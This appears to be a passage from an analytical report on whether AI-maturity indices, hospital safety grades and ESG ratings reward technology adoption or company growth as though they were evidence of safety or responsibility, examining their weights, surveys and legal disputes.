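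A bank's overall rank still gives some information about its disclosures. Across the 50 banks, the overall and Transparency ranks have a correlation of 0.82. This is partly because Transparency counts toward the overall score, but the Talent and Transparency ranks also have a correlation of 0.69. Banks that invest heavily in AI therefore tend to publish more about responsible AI, most likely because they have more money and staff for both. Mousavizadeh and Ayles noted that JPMorganChase had the most AI staff of the 50 banks and also devoted the most resources to responsible AI.

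### How banks cite the ranking

Evident presents the index as a measure of AI maturity and adoption that shows how institutions are "adopting, scaling and embedding AI". Euronews' *UBS only European bank in AI adoption top 10 led by JPMorgan Chase* (2026) reported the latest results in the same way, and JPMorganChase (2025) called itself a leader in AI adoption when it came first. These descriptions fit the index's weights.

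When Commonwealth Bank of Australia rose from fifth place to fourth, CommBank (2025) said the rise reflected its "sustained investment in responsible AI". A few months later, CommBank (2026) described the ranking as recognition of the governance, talent and transparency a bank needs "to scale AI responsibly". The chief executive of RBC (2026), a Canadian bank that came third, called its position "proof" that investing in data, research, talent and responsible AI creates a competitive advantage.

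CommBank had some grounds for its claim. Evident's co-chief executive attributed the bank's strong 2025 result to Talent and Transparency, and CommBank shared first place in a category for leadership on responsible AI. In 2026 it ranked second for Transparency. But its overall rank is poor evidence, because Capital One ranked higher with much weaker results on responsible AI. CommBank could have cited its Transparency rank instead.

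CommBank also says that its AI systems for detecting scams and fraud reduced customers' losses by around 20% in the second half of 2025. This is much closer to a safety outcome than anything in the Transparency pillar, although other factors, such as new customer habits, could also have affected losses. A bank might get credit under Leadership for publishing a result like that, but it could get the same kind of credit for announcing that AI had saved it money.

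### Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index

The 2025 Government AI Readiness Index, written by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy Oxford Insights, is a similar index for governments. It covers 195 countries with 69 indicators in six pillars. Earlier editions assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition assesses how well a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which includes supporting AI in the wider economy and limiting its harms.

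Two of the pillars are mainly about protection. Governance covers the principles and structures that protect people's rights and interests, and Resilience covers how a government handles the social, economic and security risks of widespread AI. Two others, Public Sector Adoption and Development and Diffusion, are mainly about using AI and being able to spread its use.

The scores of the Philippines and Lebanon show a good deal about the weights. Context.ph (2026) gives the pillar scores for the Philippines, and BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (2025) gives its total. Credit Libanais gives all the figures for Lebanon.

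| Pillar | Weight that fits both totals | Philippines | Lebanon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Capacity | 10% | 84.50 | 42.00 |
| Governance | 15% | 70.84 | 39.38 |
| AI Infrastructure | 25% | 48.11 | 39.62 |
| Public Sector Adoption | 15% | 69.17 | 18.65 |
| Development and Diffusion | 25% | 42.46 | 35.97 |
| Resilience | 10% | 56.62 | 25.76 |
| Simple average | | 61.95 | 33.56 |
| Published total | | 57.76 | 34.38 |

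Neither total equals the simple average, so the pillars can't all have the same weight. (The three pillars in the 2024 edition did, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*.) The weights in the table are inferred from these scores. They reproduce both totals to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if they were wrong. But scores from two countries aren't enough to determine six weights, and other combinations may also fit. BusinessWorld's figures come from the December 2025 version of the index, which Oxford Insights replaced in January. China was sixth in the first version and eighth in the second, so some totals have probably changed.

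If the weights are right, Governance and Resilience together count for 25% of the total, the same as Development and Diffusion alone. A 10-point fall in Governance lowers a country's total by 1.5 points, which a rise of 10 points in Public Sector Adoption or 6 points in Development and Diffusion would offset. The Philippines could therefore drop from 70.84 to 60.84 on Governance, rise from 42.46 to 48.46 on Development and Diffusion, and keep its total of 57.76.

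Using more AI raises scores on these pillars less directly than their names suggest. Iida and colleagues say that Public Sector Adoption depends partly on a government's ability to deliver services online. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes Kazakhstan's score of 73.59 on the pillar to its widespread digital services and online government. A country could have an excellent online tax system while using hardly any AI. Development and Diffusion depends partly on a mature AI industry and enough skilled people, which make wide use possible but don't show how much AI is used.

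Adoption belongs in an index of how well governments harness AI to benefit their citizens, because a government with strict rules and no AI may keep them safe from the technology but doesn't use it to their benefit. Iida and colleagues also recognise that wider adoption creates problems "at a greater scale and severity", and give this as a reason for broadening the index. A weighted sum can't fully reflect this, because it gives Resilience the same weight in a country that uses AI for a few decisions as in one that uses it for millions.

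The press description again emphasizes responsibility. BusinessWorld wrote that the index measures the "effective and responsible integration of AI into public services". That partly describes the index's old purpose, and "responsible" overstates what the total measures, since governance and resilience probably make up a quarter of it.

### Deloitte's link between governance and deployment

The Trustworthy AI Governance Index for banks, from the consultancy Deloitte, has 41 indicators in five equally weighted pillars: principles and policy, organisational structure, people and skills, procedures and controls, and monitoring. The index does not count adoption. Deloitte instead presents deployment as a benefit associated with a high score.

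Deloitte collected 135 responses in 2026. Its own team surveyed 24 heads of AI governance at large banks that regulators consider important to the financial system. A survey company then questioned 111 senior employees at a wider range of banks. Each answer gets 1 point for early practice and up to 5 for fully embedded practice, and the average becomes a score out of 100:

score = (average answer − 1) / 4 × 100

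An average answer of 3 gives a score of 50. Deloitte sorted the banks into four levels by score and compared how much AI they used.

| Level | Score | Business areas with fully implemented AI (out of 10) | Employees who use AI weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 0–25 | 0.7 | 71% |
| Rudimentary | 26–50 | 2.2 | 54% |
| Established | 51–80 | 4.2 | 64% |
| Optimised | 81–100 | 5.5 | 71% |

Better-governed banks had fully implemented AI in more parts of the business. In a regression on the 111 responses from the survey company, which controlled for bank size, country and the share of employees using AI, a ten-point higher index score was associated with full implementation in about 0.65 more business areas. This is decent evidence that governance doesn't prevent adoption, but it doesn't show that governance causes it. Banks that use more AI also have more reason to build controls, and Deloitte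 acknowledges that well-run banks may be better at both.

Employees' weekly use of AI follows a different pattern, and is the same at the worst-governed banks as at the best-governed. Deloitte suggests that half-developed governance makes AI a burden to use, or drives employees to tools the bank hasn't approved and can't see. Either could be true, but only about a tenth of the banks were in the worst-governed, "ad hoc" group, so its average may be unreliable. In any case, if 71% of a bank's staff use AI every week, you can't tell from that figure whether the bank is in the best-governed group or the worst.

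The link with revenue is much weaker. Deloitte reports that a score ten points higher on the index was associated with revenue growth about 10 percentage points higher. The estimate comes from 87 mostly smaller banks that reported their own revenue. The growth figures run to the "following expected year", so at least some of them are partly forecasts. The model accounts for 14% of the variation in growth, or 4% after adjusting for the number of variables. Deloitte warns in an appendix against reading the result as the return a particular bank could expect, but calls it "the prize for improvement" at the front of the report.

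None of this is evidence about safety, because the study has no data on the number of incidents at each bank or the harm to its customers. Deloitte cites an OECD database in which publicly reported AI incidents and hazards in financial services rose almost eightfold between 2022 and 2025, but those counts cover the whole sector, so they can't show whether banks with high scores had fewer incidents. The counts also depend on how much AI the sector used and how closely journalists covered it.

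Good governance may well make each use of AI safer, but it would have to make a big difference to reduce total harm as well. An optimised bank has fully implemented AI in 2.5 times as many business areas as a rudimentary one. If each area has about the same exposure, the optimised bank's incident rate must be below 40% of the other bank's rate for its total to be lower. (A summary page near the front of Deloitte's report puts this ratio at 5, which doesn't match the 5.5 and 2.2 given later.)

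The scores are self-assessments, and they depend on who gives them. None of the 24 heads of AI governance gave answers that put their bank in the optimised group, compared with 16% of the other executives. The heads also scored controls (58 against 67) and monitoring (55 against 66) lower, but organisational structure much higher. The two groups work at different sets of banks, which might explain some of the difference, but the people who run the controls may well know more about where the controls fail.

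Many banks might struggle to produce the missing safety data. Deloitte found that only 28% of banks keep more than half of their AI uses in a central register, and a bank that doesn't know where it uses AI can't measure its exposure. The exact figure is doubtful because Deloitte also says that the average share of uses in the register is 68% at systemically important banks and 73% at others. If 72% of banks registered half or fewer of their uses, the average across all banks could be at most 64%.

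### Models that keep responsibility separate

Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model (2023) has five levels and 24 dimensions, none of which measures how widely an organisation uses AI. The dimensions cover the organisation's culture and policies, how its teams work together, and how they identify, measure and reduce risks. Microsoft also discourages users from turning the levels into a score. Without a total, more training can't make up for poor monitoring, and product launches can't make up for a weakness in any dimension.

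This makes the model much less convenient. A board that wants to know whether the company improved gets up to 24 answers, and a buyer can't use them to rank suppliers. A team with no live system is also still at a disadvantage because it can't show that it monitors one well, but a team with one well-monitored system can reach the same level as a team with fifty.

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), a survey of 1,000 organisations in 20 industries and 19 regions, separated responsibility from adoption in a different way. Reuel and colleagues, from Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, distinguished organisational maturity, which covers company-wide processes such as governance and risk management, from operational maturity, which covers the measures companies apply to their AI systems to reduce problems such as discrimination, unreliability and loss of privacy. They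 found progress on responsible AI, but also a gap between what organisations planned and what they carried out.

An average would hide that gap, because a company with strong processes and weak measures could score the same as one that is moderate on both. Like Deloitte's, the survey relies on companies' own answers, so the real gap could be larger. Neither kind of maturity rises just because a company uses more AI, and operational maturity may become harder to maintain as it adds systems.

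The AI Maturity Model (2023) from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, falls between these two and the mixed indices. It measures how well an organisation adopts AI, and one of its six pillars is ethical, equitable and responsible use. The other five cover strategy, organisation, technology, data, and the performance and application of AI. A manager who read the six results separately would notice if responsible use was weak. If the manager averaged them with equal weights, a gain of one level in data would offset a loss of one level in responsible use. Responsible use would still count for a sixth of the result, compared with a tenth in Evident's index.

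### Whether scale shows that governance works

There is a reasonable case for counting scale as evidence of responsibility, because an unused policy proves little. A bank with only two small pilots can write an excellent AI policy in a few weeks, but no one will find out whether it works. A bank with 200 systems has had to decide who approves them, keep track of them and deal with their failures. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) calls strong governance the "cornerstone" of successful adoption, but finds that governments focus on guidance rather than enforcement. A score based only on documents could rate such governments highly.

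In a regulated industry, scale might even require good governance. An interviewee in The Financial Revolutionist's *AI's uneven takeoff in banking* said banks are cautious because regulators take an interest whenever they release a new use of AI. If regulators reliably stopped careless banks from expanding, wide deployment would be a sign that a bank was careful. The correlation between Talent and Transparency in Evident's rankings fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that rich banks have more of everything.

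Other evidence suggests that weak governance does not always keep banks from deploying AI at scale. Deloitte's ad hoc banks, for example, use AI heavily. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on an FT Longitude survey, sponsored by SAS and Microsoft, of 300 bank executives. Only 18% said their banks had fully operational, embedded governance for AI models, and 63% would consider using less transparent AI if it performed better. If governance were simply a condition for deploying AI at scale, few executives would see a trade-off between the two.

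Even if the filter worked well, it would support scoring how well an organisation governs its AI, rather than how much it uses. Some of Deloitte's indicators measure governance in this way. For example, 72% of banks have mandatory controls for designing AI systems, but only 55% have them for monitoring those systems afterwards. About 60% monitor the risks of traditional and generative AI throughout implementation, compared with 44% for AI agents, which can carry out tasks with less supervision. An unused policy does little to raise indicators like these, and they needn't rise with deployment volume. If a bank monitors 80 of its 100 AI systems, its coverage is 80%. If it then adds 100 unmonitored systems, its coverage falls to 40%, while its score on an index that counts disclosed uses of AI could rise.

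## What hospital grades show about scoring technology adoption as safety

US hospitals are a useful comparison for AI because there is data on both their use of technology and harm to their patients. The Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit, gives most general hospitals a safety grade from A to F twice a year. Part of the grade depends on whether a hospital uses software to order medicines and scans bar codes before giving medicines to patients.

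### How Leapfrog calculates the grade

The Leapfrog Group's *Scoring Methodology Spring 2026* (2026) bases a hospital's grade on up to 22 measures. Twelve cover processes and structures, such as staffing and equipment, and ten cover outcomes. Each group makes up half of the grade.

| | Measures | Share of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised ordering of medicines | 1 | 6.1% |
| Bar-code scanning of medicines | 1 | 5.9% |
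| Intensive care doctors | 1 | 6.8% |
| Nursing hours per patient | 1 | 4.7% |
| Hand hygiene | 1 | 4.9% |
| Leadership and safety culture | 2 | 6.3% |
| Patients' ratings of communication and care | 5 | 15.3% |
| Infections | 5 | 21.6% |
| Composite of ten surgical and other complications | 1 | 15.0% |
| Falls, air bubbles in the blood, and objects left in after surgery | 3 | 11.5% |
| Deaths of surgical patients with treatable complications | 1 | 2.0% |

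Leapfrog converts each result into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between a hospital and the national average. It reverses the sign for outcomes, so that less harm gives a higher z-score, and then calculates

score = 3 + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

A hospital that is average on everything scores 3. *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026) reports that an A required at least 3.202 in fall 2026 and that hospitals below 1.837 got an F. Leapfrog used the same cut-offs in spring.

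The weights come from a published formula:

evidence + (impact × opportunity × number of component measures)

Leapfrog gives computerised ordering 2 for evidence, because studies support it, and 3 for impact, because it affects many patients and can prevent serious harm. Its opportunity score, which is higher for measures on which hospitals differ more, is 1.38. Its weight is therefore 2 + 3 × 1.38 = 6.14, or 6.1% after Leapfrog scales the weights in each half of the grade to total 50%. The impact scores involve judgement, but Leapfrog at least has to consider whether a technology prevents harm before giving hospitals credit for it.

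Technology can still compensate for harm in a hospital's score. A hospital that moves from the lowest to the highest band for computerised ordering gains about 0.16 points. That would offset either a 22% rise in the composite of complications from the national average or a fourfold rise in bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes that deliver medicine into a large vein).

Bar-code scanning affects the score about as much. A hospital that is average on everything else would score 2.74 with both technologies in the lowest band and 3.06, still too low for an A, with both in the highest.

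The z-scores can also make a technology count for more once nearly every hospital has it. If 97% of hospitals were in the top band for computerised ordering and the rest in the bottom one, the standard deviation would fall by more than half. The difference between the bands would be worth about 0.32 points instead of 0.16, even if the software prevented no more harm than before.

### Testing whether the software works

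*The Leapfrog Hospital Survey Scoring Algorithms* (Leapfrog Group, 2026) combines the share of medication orders that staff enter by computer with the results of a test that uses trial orders to check whether the software gives the right warnings. A hospital therefore doesn't get full marks just for using ordering software. The table shows how Leapfrog's performance bands convert into the points used for the grade.

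| Orders entered by computer | 60% or more of test orders correct | 50–59% | 40–49% | Under 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | 100 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| 75–84% | 100 | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| 50–74% | 70 | 70 | 40 | 15 |
| Under 50% | 70 | 40 | 40 | 15 |

A hospital with no ordering software gets 15 points under the 2026 survey rules. The spring grades used answers from 2025, but Leapfrog lists no change to this measure between the two years.

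A hospital still earns some credit for adoption when its software does badly. If the software gets only 35% of test orders right, raising its use from 60% to 90% of orders increases the hospital's points from 15 to 40, which adds about 0.05 to its overall score.

That credit may well be deserved. Suppose the software catches 35% of the dangerous orders entered through it, and no one catches any of the others. At 60% use, it catches 21% of the hospital's dangerous orders, and at 90% use it catches 31.5%. Wider use then makes patients safer, unless doctors and pharmacists become less careful because they rely on the software.

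In other cases, Leapfrog favours accuracy over use. By the same arithmetic, a hospital that enters 90% of orders with software that catches 39% of the dangerous ones would catch 35% overall and get 40 points. One that enters 45% of orders with software that catches 60% would catch 27% overall but get 70 points. This scoring might be reasonable if extending good software to more wards is easier than fixing bad software, but the second hospital's patients are less safe for now.

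The standard for full marks is also fairly low, since the software can get up to 40% of test orders wrong. *CPOE systems prevent some medication errors, but miss nearly 40%* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that across 1,750 hospitals in the 2015 survey, the software failed to flag about 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones.

*Leapfrog Hospital & ASC Surveys* (Danforth, 2025) reports that 90% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard for computerised ordering by 2024. Most participating hospitals therefore used the software widely and passed the test, but the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous orders the software still missed. If the pass mark was also 60% in 2024, software that performed no better than the 2015 average could have passed.

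The bar-code measure has four standards:

- the hospital uses scanning in all applicable units
- staff scan the patient and the medicine at least 95% of the time
- the system offers five kinds of warning, including for the wrong patient or dose
- the hospital has at least six of eight measures to prevent workarounds, such as observing staff as they use the system

A hospital that meets all four standards earns 100 points, three earns 75, two earns 50, and one or none earns 25. A hospital can therefore get 50 points by meeting only the two standards for use. Leapfrog checks which warnings the system offers, but the bar-code measure has no test like the one for ordering software.

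Leapfrog's survey also has a measure that depends on adoption alone. Paediatric hospitals reach the top band for computerised ordering if they enter at least 85% of orders by computer, however many errors the software catches. Free-standing paediatric hospitals don't get a letter grade, but parents can see their result on this measure on Leapfrog's website.

### Do digitally mature hospitals have better outcomes?

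The Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS), a non-profit, runs the Electronic Medical Record Assessment Model (EMRAM), a maturity model for hospital records. Hospitals at level 0 haven't installed all the main systems for departments such as the laboratory and pharmacy. Level 4 adds computerised ordering, and levels 6 and 7 require advanced features and wide use by staff. A hospital can only advance by deploying more technology, as with many AI maturity models.

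*Digital Maturity as a Predictor of Quality and Safety Outcomes* (Wright, 2024) compared the spring 2019 Leapfrog grades of 162 US hospitals at digital maturity levels 6 and 7 with those of 864 at level 0. The digitally advanced hospitals had 3.25 times the odds of a higher grade (95% confidence interval 2.33 to 4.55). The analysis controlled for size, ownership, location, and whether a hospital was a teaching hospital or referral centre.

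The 3.25 figure is a ratio of odds, so advanced hospitals were less than 3.25 times as likely to get an A. If 30% of level 0 hospitals got an A, for example, the ratio would imply that about 58% of advanced hospitals did, roughly twice the share.

EMRAM levels and Leapfrog grades are linked partly because both count some of the same technologies. Computerised ordering and bar-code scanning raise a hospital's score on each, so the two measures would be correlated even if neither technology helped patients.

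But this overlap probably explains only a small part of the result. Advanced hospitals had 2.29 times the odds of fully meeting Leapfrog's ordering standard and 1.51 times the odds of fully meeting its bar-code scanning standard. Even if every hospital that missed a standard got the lowest possible points, the difference in these two measures would raise the advanced group's average score by at most about 0.05 under the spring 2026 weights. This is a rough estimate because the weights were different in 2019, but 0.05 is small compared with the 0.2 that separates an average hospital from an A.

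The advanced hospitals also did better on other process measures, including leadership, nursing workforce and intensive care staffing. These measures count towards the grade but don't show how patients fared, which needs separate analysis, so Wright tested 14 patient outcomes.

| Outcomes | Tested | Significantly better at advanced hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 5 | Central-line bloodstream infections |
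| Deaths and complications | 7 | Pressure ulcers, collapsed lungs, accidental punctures or cuts |
| Falls and objects left in after surgery | 2 | None |

Four of the 14 tests gave significant results, when chance alone would typically produce about one. This supports the argument that the better grades partly reflect better care. But the three differences in complications were tiny, at about six pressure ulcers, seven punctures or cuts and one collapsed lung per 100,000 discharges. There was no significant difference in deaths among surgical patients with treatable complications, or in four of the five infections. The paper's conclusion that advanced hospitals had "reduced infection rates" is therefore too broad.

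The paper also says that central-line infections were 21% lower at advanced hospitals. Its ratio of 1.21 means that they were 21% higher at level 0 hospitals, or about 17% lower at advanced ones. More seriously, the labels in its outcome tables suggest more harm at advanced hospitals. The labels are probably wrong, because the methods section's explanation of the infection ratios supports the paper's interpretation, but the mismatch is another reason for caution.

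Even if the differences are real, the study can't show that technology caused them. Its data cover only one point in time, so hospitals that were already safe may have been more likely to invest in technology. Better-run or richer hospitals might also have both better software and fewer infections. This is plausible because the advanced hospitals scored much better on nursing workforce, and nurses do a lot of the work that prevents infections and pressure ulcers.

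Wright excluded levels 1 to 5 because fewer than 20 hospitals were at those levels, so the study can't show whether each step up makes patients safer. Hospitals often don't repeat the assessment until they expect to reach level 6, so some at level 0 may have had much better technology than their level suggests. The co-authors include people from Leapfrog and HIMSS, the organisations behind the two ratings, although the paper declares no conflicts of interest.

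Earlier evidence doesn't settle the question. A US programme that began in 2009 paid hospitals $21.8 billion to adopt electronic records, and 98% of hospitals took part. Wright reviewed earlier research and found clear evidence that the programme increased adoption, but limited evidence about its effects on quality and safety. Some critics described the programme as a "check the box" exercise. Other studies linked electronic records to better outcomes, but also to heavier workloads and staff burnout. Safety reportedly got worse after the pandemic began, even as hospitals became more digital, though the pandemic itself is an obvious explanation.

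A more convincing study would track the same hospitals before and after they adopted a system, and compare them with similar hospitals that adopted it later. It would measure safety only by outcomes, so that adopting the system would not in itself raise a hospital's score.

### The ruling on hospitals that skipped the survey

Seven of the twelve process measures depend on Leapfrog's survey, which is voluntary. In fall 2024, Leapfrog changed how it scored hospitals with no recent survey data, assigning them scores on four measures: computerised ordering, bar-code scanning, intensive care staffing and hand hygiene. Mayer (2026), in *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*, reports that these were the lowest scores available. A hospital with excellent ordering software could therefore get the same points as one with none.

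Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare got Ds and Fs from Leapfrog and sued it in April 2025. On March 6, 2026, Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled that Leapfrog had violated Florida's law on unfair and deceptive business practices. He wrote that Leapfrog's grading change "has no scientific basis, unfairly penalizes non-participating hospitals, and misrepresents hospital safety", as quoted in the American Hospital Association's summary, *Florida district court rules Leapfrog used deceptive practices* (2026).

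According to Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog ordered to remove safety grades for 5 Tenet hospitals*, Middlebrooks also found that Leapfrog had tried to pressure hospitals into taking part, for its own financial benefit. He ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades, stop grading them with that method or a similar one, and tell its paying licensees about the ruling.

The trial didn't settle whether the assigned scores made a "meaningful difference" to the grades, although the judge thought several considerations supported the hospitals. Under the spring 2026 weights, a hospital in the lowest band on all four measures, with no data on the other three survey measures and average results on everything else, would score about 2.42 instead of 3. That is a big loss, but the hospital would also need poor results elsewhere to get an F.

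Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that other raters commonly assign scores this way and that the method hadn't harmed the five hospitals' scores. She said Leapfrog's expert panel had supported the change, and she warned that the ruling could let companies sue over a lower credit rating.

Leapfrog had also defended its grades by saying, in Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group releases Hospital Safety Grades, defying Tenet Healthcare legal threat*, that Tenet's hospitals were 12 times as likely as other US hospitals to get an F in fall 2024. But those grades were the first to use the disputed method, so they aren't independent evidence that the hospitals were unsafe. Outcome data alone would be better evidence.

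Leapfrog went beyond the order's requirements and gave no grade in spring 2026 to about 450 hospitals because they hadn't taken part in the survey. Without assigned scores, a hospital with no survey data lacks seven process measures, and Leapfrog allows only six to be missing. Patients get no overall grade for these hospitals, even where public data on infections and complications exist.

In June, Middlebrooks rejected Leapfrog's challenge to his ruling. He also denied the hospitals' request for $10.5 million in legal fees, but said they could ask again after all appeals ended. Mayer (2026) reports in *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* that Leapfrog then went to a federal appeals court, arguing that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment. News organisations have backed Leapfrog, according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings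 Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*.

In March, Binder said a new method would let Leapfrog grade every hospital by fall. But when the fall grades came out on November 18, 447 of the 2,813 hospitals in Leapfrog's calculations (about 16%) still had none. Days later, Florida's attorney general sued Leapfrog and Binder. Gay (2026) reports in *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades* that the state accuses them of misleading consumers by giving hospitals the lowest scores without supporting data.

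### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea AI scores could take from hospital grades is the test of ordering software. A bank index could combine the share of fraud checks that use AI with how much fraud the system catches in a standard test. A bank that used a poor system everywhere would then get less credit than one that used a good system everywhere. The test should also count false alarms, and the bank would have to repeat it whenever it replaced the model.

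A shared test works best for AI systems with a narrow purpose. Hospitals broadly agree on what makes a medicine order dangerous, so they can all take a similar test. An adoption rate for AI may cover everything from drafting emails to approving loans, and no single test could show whether all of those uses are safe.

The number of medicines a hospital orders depends mostly on its patients, so wider use of the software means more of those orders are checked. Similarly, wider use of payment-screening software lets a bank check more of the payments it would process anyway. Wider use of a chatbot can add to exposure, so awarding points for it is much harder to justify.

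The hospital study also shows how to examine claims that AI maturity makes companies safer. If monitoring tools count toward both an AI maturity index and a safety rating, companies with more tools will tend to score well on both. Researchers should first remove the shared indicators, then check whether more mature companies cause less harm. They can do this for hospitals because a federal agency calculates many complication rates from insurance claims. Most industries that use AI have no comparable record of the harm it causes, so it would be hard to base half of an AI index's score on outcomes, as Leapfrog does for hospitals.

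The legal risk is harder to predict. Giving no points to AI companies that refuse to disclose information is similar to what Leapfrog did, but the ruling applies one state's law, and Leapfrog has appealed. The ruling also depended partly on Leapfrog's claim that its grades fully and accurately represented patient safety. A scorecard that openly presented the missing points as a penalty for secrecy would probably be easier to defend.

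## ESG ratings, company size and growth

ESG ratings assess companies' environmental, social and governance records or risks. Investors use them to help decide what to buy, and some companies use them to choose suppliers. Raters draw on several kinds of evidence. Clarity AI, for example, combines figures on current performance with checks on which policies a company has and news about controversies, and it deducts more points for more severe controversies. Size and growth can raise an AI company's rating even if the rating doesn't count AI use.

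### Risk to the company and harm to others

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), a law on ESG rating providers, distinguishes between the financial risk that environmental, social and governance problems pose to a company and the company's own impact on society and the environment. A rating can assess either or both, and assessing both is known as double materiality. Many ratings cover only the financial risk, so a good rating doesn't necessarily mean that a company does little harm.

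A company's financial risk can fall while the harm it causes rises. Suppose a chatbot company with revenue of $1 billion pays $50 million a year to settle claims from people its product has hurt. A few years later, it has revenue of $10 billion and pays $200 million a year. If the settlements reflect the harm, total harm has quadrupled, but the cost has fallen from 5% of revenue to 2%, so shareholders face less financial risk. Harm that nobody can sue over might not affect the company's ESG rating.

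S&P Global (2026), one of the largest raters, says it evaluates both financial risks and impacts. But its *CSA Methodology Handbook 2026* (2026), which explains the questionnaire behind the company's ESG score, says the weight of each topic depends on its financial materiality in the industry. A serious harm could therefore get little weight if it costs companies little.

### How disclosure favours larger companies

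Raters depend heavily on what companies publish, and large companies can afford staff to write policies, collect data and fill in questionnaires. A rater might check 20 practices and accept only public documents as evidence. If two companies have equally good practices, but the larger has published documents on 18 of the 20 and the smaller on nine, they would score 90% and 45%.

Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel (2019), in *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score*, looked for company-size bias in ASSET4, a Thomson Reuters database with 157 active environmental, social and governance (ESG) indicators. They found that scores rose with company size, the resources a company had for providing ESG data, and the amount of data available. They explained this through organisational legitimacy, the idea that companies try to show they meet society's expectations. They questioned whether the scores gave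 large companies an advantage without providing the information investors needed.

Refinitiv, which took over the database, said it had minimised the bias. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* tested the new version with the same kind of statistical model and found that the bias remained. Mirova's *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, an asset manager's summary of work by Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, reports that the bias had grown since 2019. The researchers measured size by employees, assets, market value and revenue, so the result doesn't depend on one definition. Klein and Zwergel also worked on the original study, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

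*Evaluating ESG performance* (2024) also found a positive association between size and ESG scores, among 4,525 US companies. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) found the association at every rating agency it covered, but its strength varied widely between agencies. The researchers doubt the legitimacy explanation for this reason. If large companies scored higher because they worked harder to look responsible, one would expect all agencies to reward them about equally. The association was also not statistically significant for many combinations of agency and industry, which could mean that size doesn't matter there or that the groups were too small to detect an effect.

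The correlation alone can't show that large companies get more credit than they deserve, because they may have better safety teams and equipment. *Sustainability Matters* argues that their higher ratings don't necessarily reflect better performance, since many rating methods score a company higher for disclosing data than for omitting it. A good test would compare large and small companies only on outcomes that someone else records, such as accidents reported to a regulator. If the large companies' advantage disappeared, disclosure would be the likely explanation for their higher ratings.

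None of these studies measured AI use, and a difference between large and small companies doesn't prove that a company's rating rises as it grows. But a company that expands by selling AI can pay for more reporting, so its rating could improve even if its products became no safer.

### Emissions per unit of revenue

Growth can also improve a rating through intensity measures, which divide a harm by a company's output or revenue. S&P Global uses revenue to normalise companies' data on climate, energy, water and waste. The table shows how this could work for a hypothetical cloud computing company.

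| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $18 billion | +80% |
| Emissions | 1 million tonnes | 1.5 million tonnes | +50% |
| Emissions per $1 million of revenue | 100 tonnes | 83 tonnes | −17% |

Emissions intensity falls whenever revenue grows faster than emissions. To keep total emissions at 1 million tonnes, the company would have had to cut its intensity to about 56 tonnes per $1 million of revenue.

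Revenue is a worse denominator than the number of tasks or users, because it depends on prices. If the company had raised its prices by 20% and sold the same services, its intensity would also have fallen by 17%. S&P Global prefers revenue figures that exclude exchange-rate changes, but that adjustment doesn't remove the effect of higher prices.

Still, total emissions favour small companies, as raw incident counts do. Growth by a relatively clean company can also reduce the world's emissions. If the cloud company won its extra $8 billion of business from a competitor that emitted 150 tonnes per $1 million, the competitor's emissions would fall by 1.2 million tonnes, while the cloud company's would rise by 0.5 million. If the extra business came from new demand, no reduction elsewhere would offset the increase.

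The choice of emissions indicator matters for AI because data centres use so much electricity. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Reality* (Felleca, Bird and Rojas, 2026), by analysts at the rater Sustainalytics, reports that demand from data centres is significantly increasing carbon emissions and that companies are struggling to meet their climate targets. As an AI company built more data centres, an indicator of total emissions would get worse, but an indicator of emissions relative to revenue could improve.

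### Emissions that a product is supposed to prevent

Some companies also claim credit for emissions that their customers avoided by using their products. The usual calculation is

avoided emissions = units sold × (emissions of the alternative − emissions of the product)

Suppose a company sells 100,000 heat pumps, and the electricity for each one causes 1 tonne of emissions a year. The emissions avoided depend on how customers would otherwise have heated their homes.

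| Alternative | Emissions of the alternative, per home | Emissions avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gas boilers | 3 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes |
| Half gas boilers, half a competitor's heat pumps | 2 tonnes on average | 100,000 tonnes |
| A competitor's heat pumps | 1 tonne | 0 |
| No heating | 0 | −100,000 tonnes |

The company has an incentive to assume that every customer would otherwise have bought a gas boiler, because each sale then adds 2 tonnes to its claim, and doubling sales doubles the claim. The maker of the heat pump's compressor could claim the same 2 tonnes, so the companies' combined claims can exceed the real reduction.

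The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions, requires companies to report avoided emissions separately from their own. A company therefore can't subtract 200,000 avoided tonnes from its factories' emissions. Guidance from the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, first published in 2023, also expects a company to have a credible plan for its own emissions before claiming avoided ones, and to compare its product with the most likely alternative. But no one can observe what customers would have done without the product, so companies still have a lot of room to choose a favourable assumption.

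Ratings can reward sales of "green" products without calculating avoided emissions. *Proposed Changes to the 2026 S&P Global Corporate Sustainability Assessment* (2026), by the sustainability consultancy Anthesis, describes a new question about whether a company has a target for increasing revenue from sustainable products, invests in them and gives staff incentives to sell them. S&P Global included a question on sustainable product programmes in its 2026 handbook for software companies. The question also covers how a company decides which products are sustainable, and this should exclude some dubious ones. But a target for higher sales doesn't show whether the products will replace something worse.

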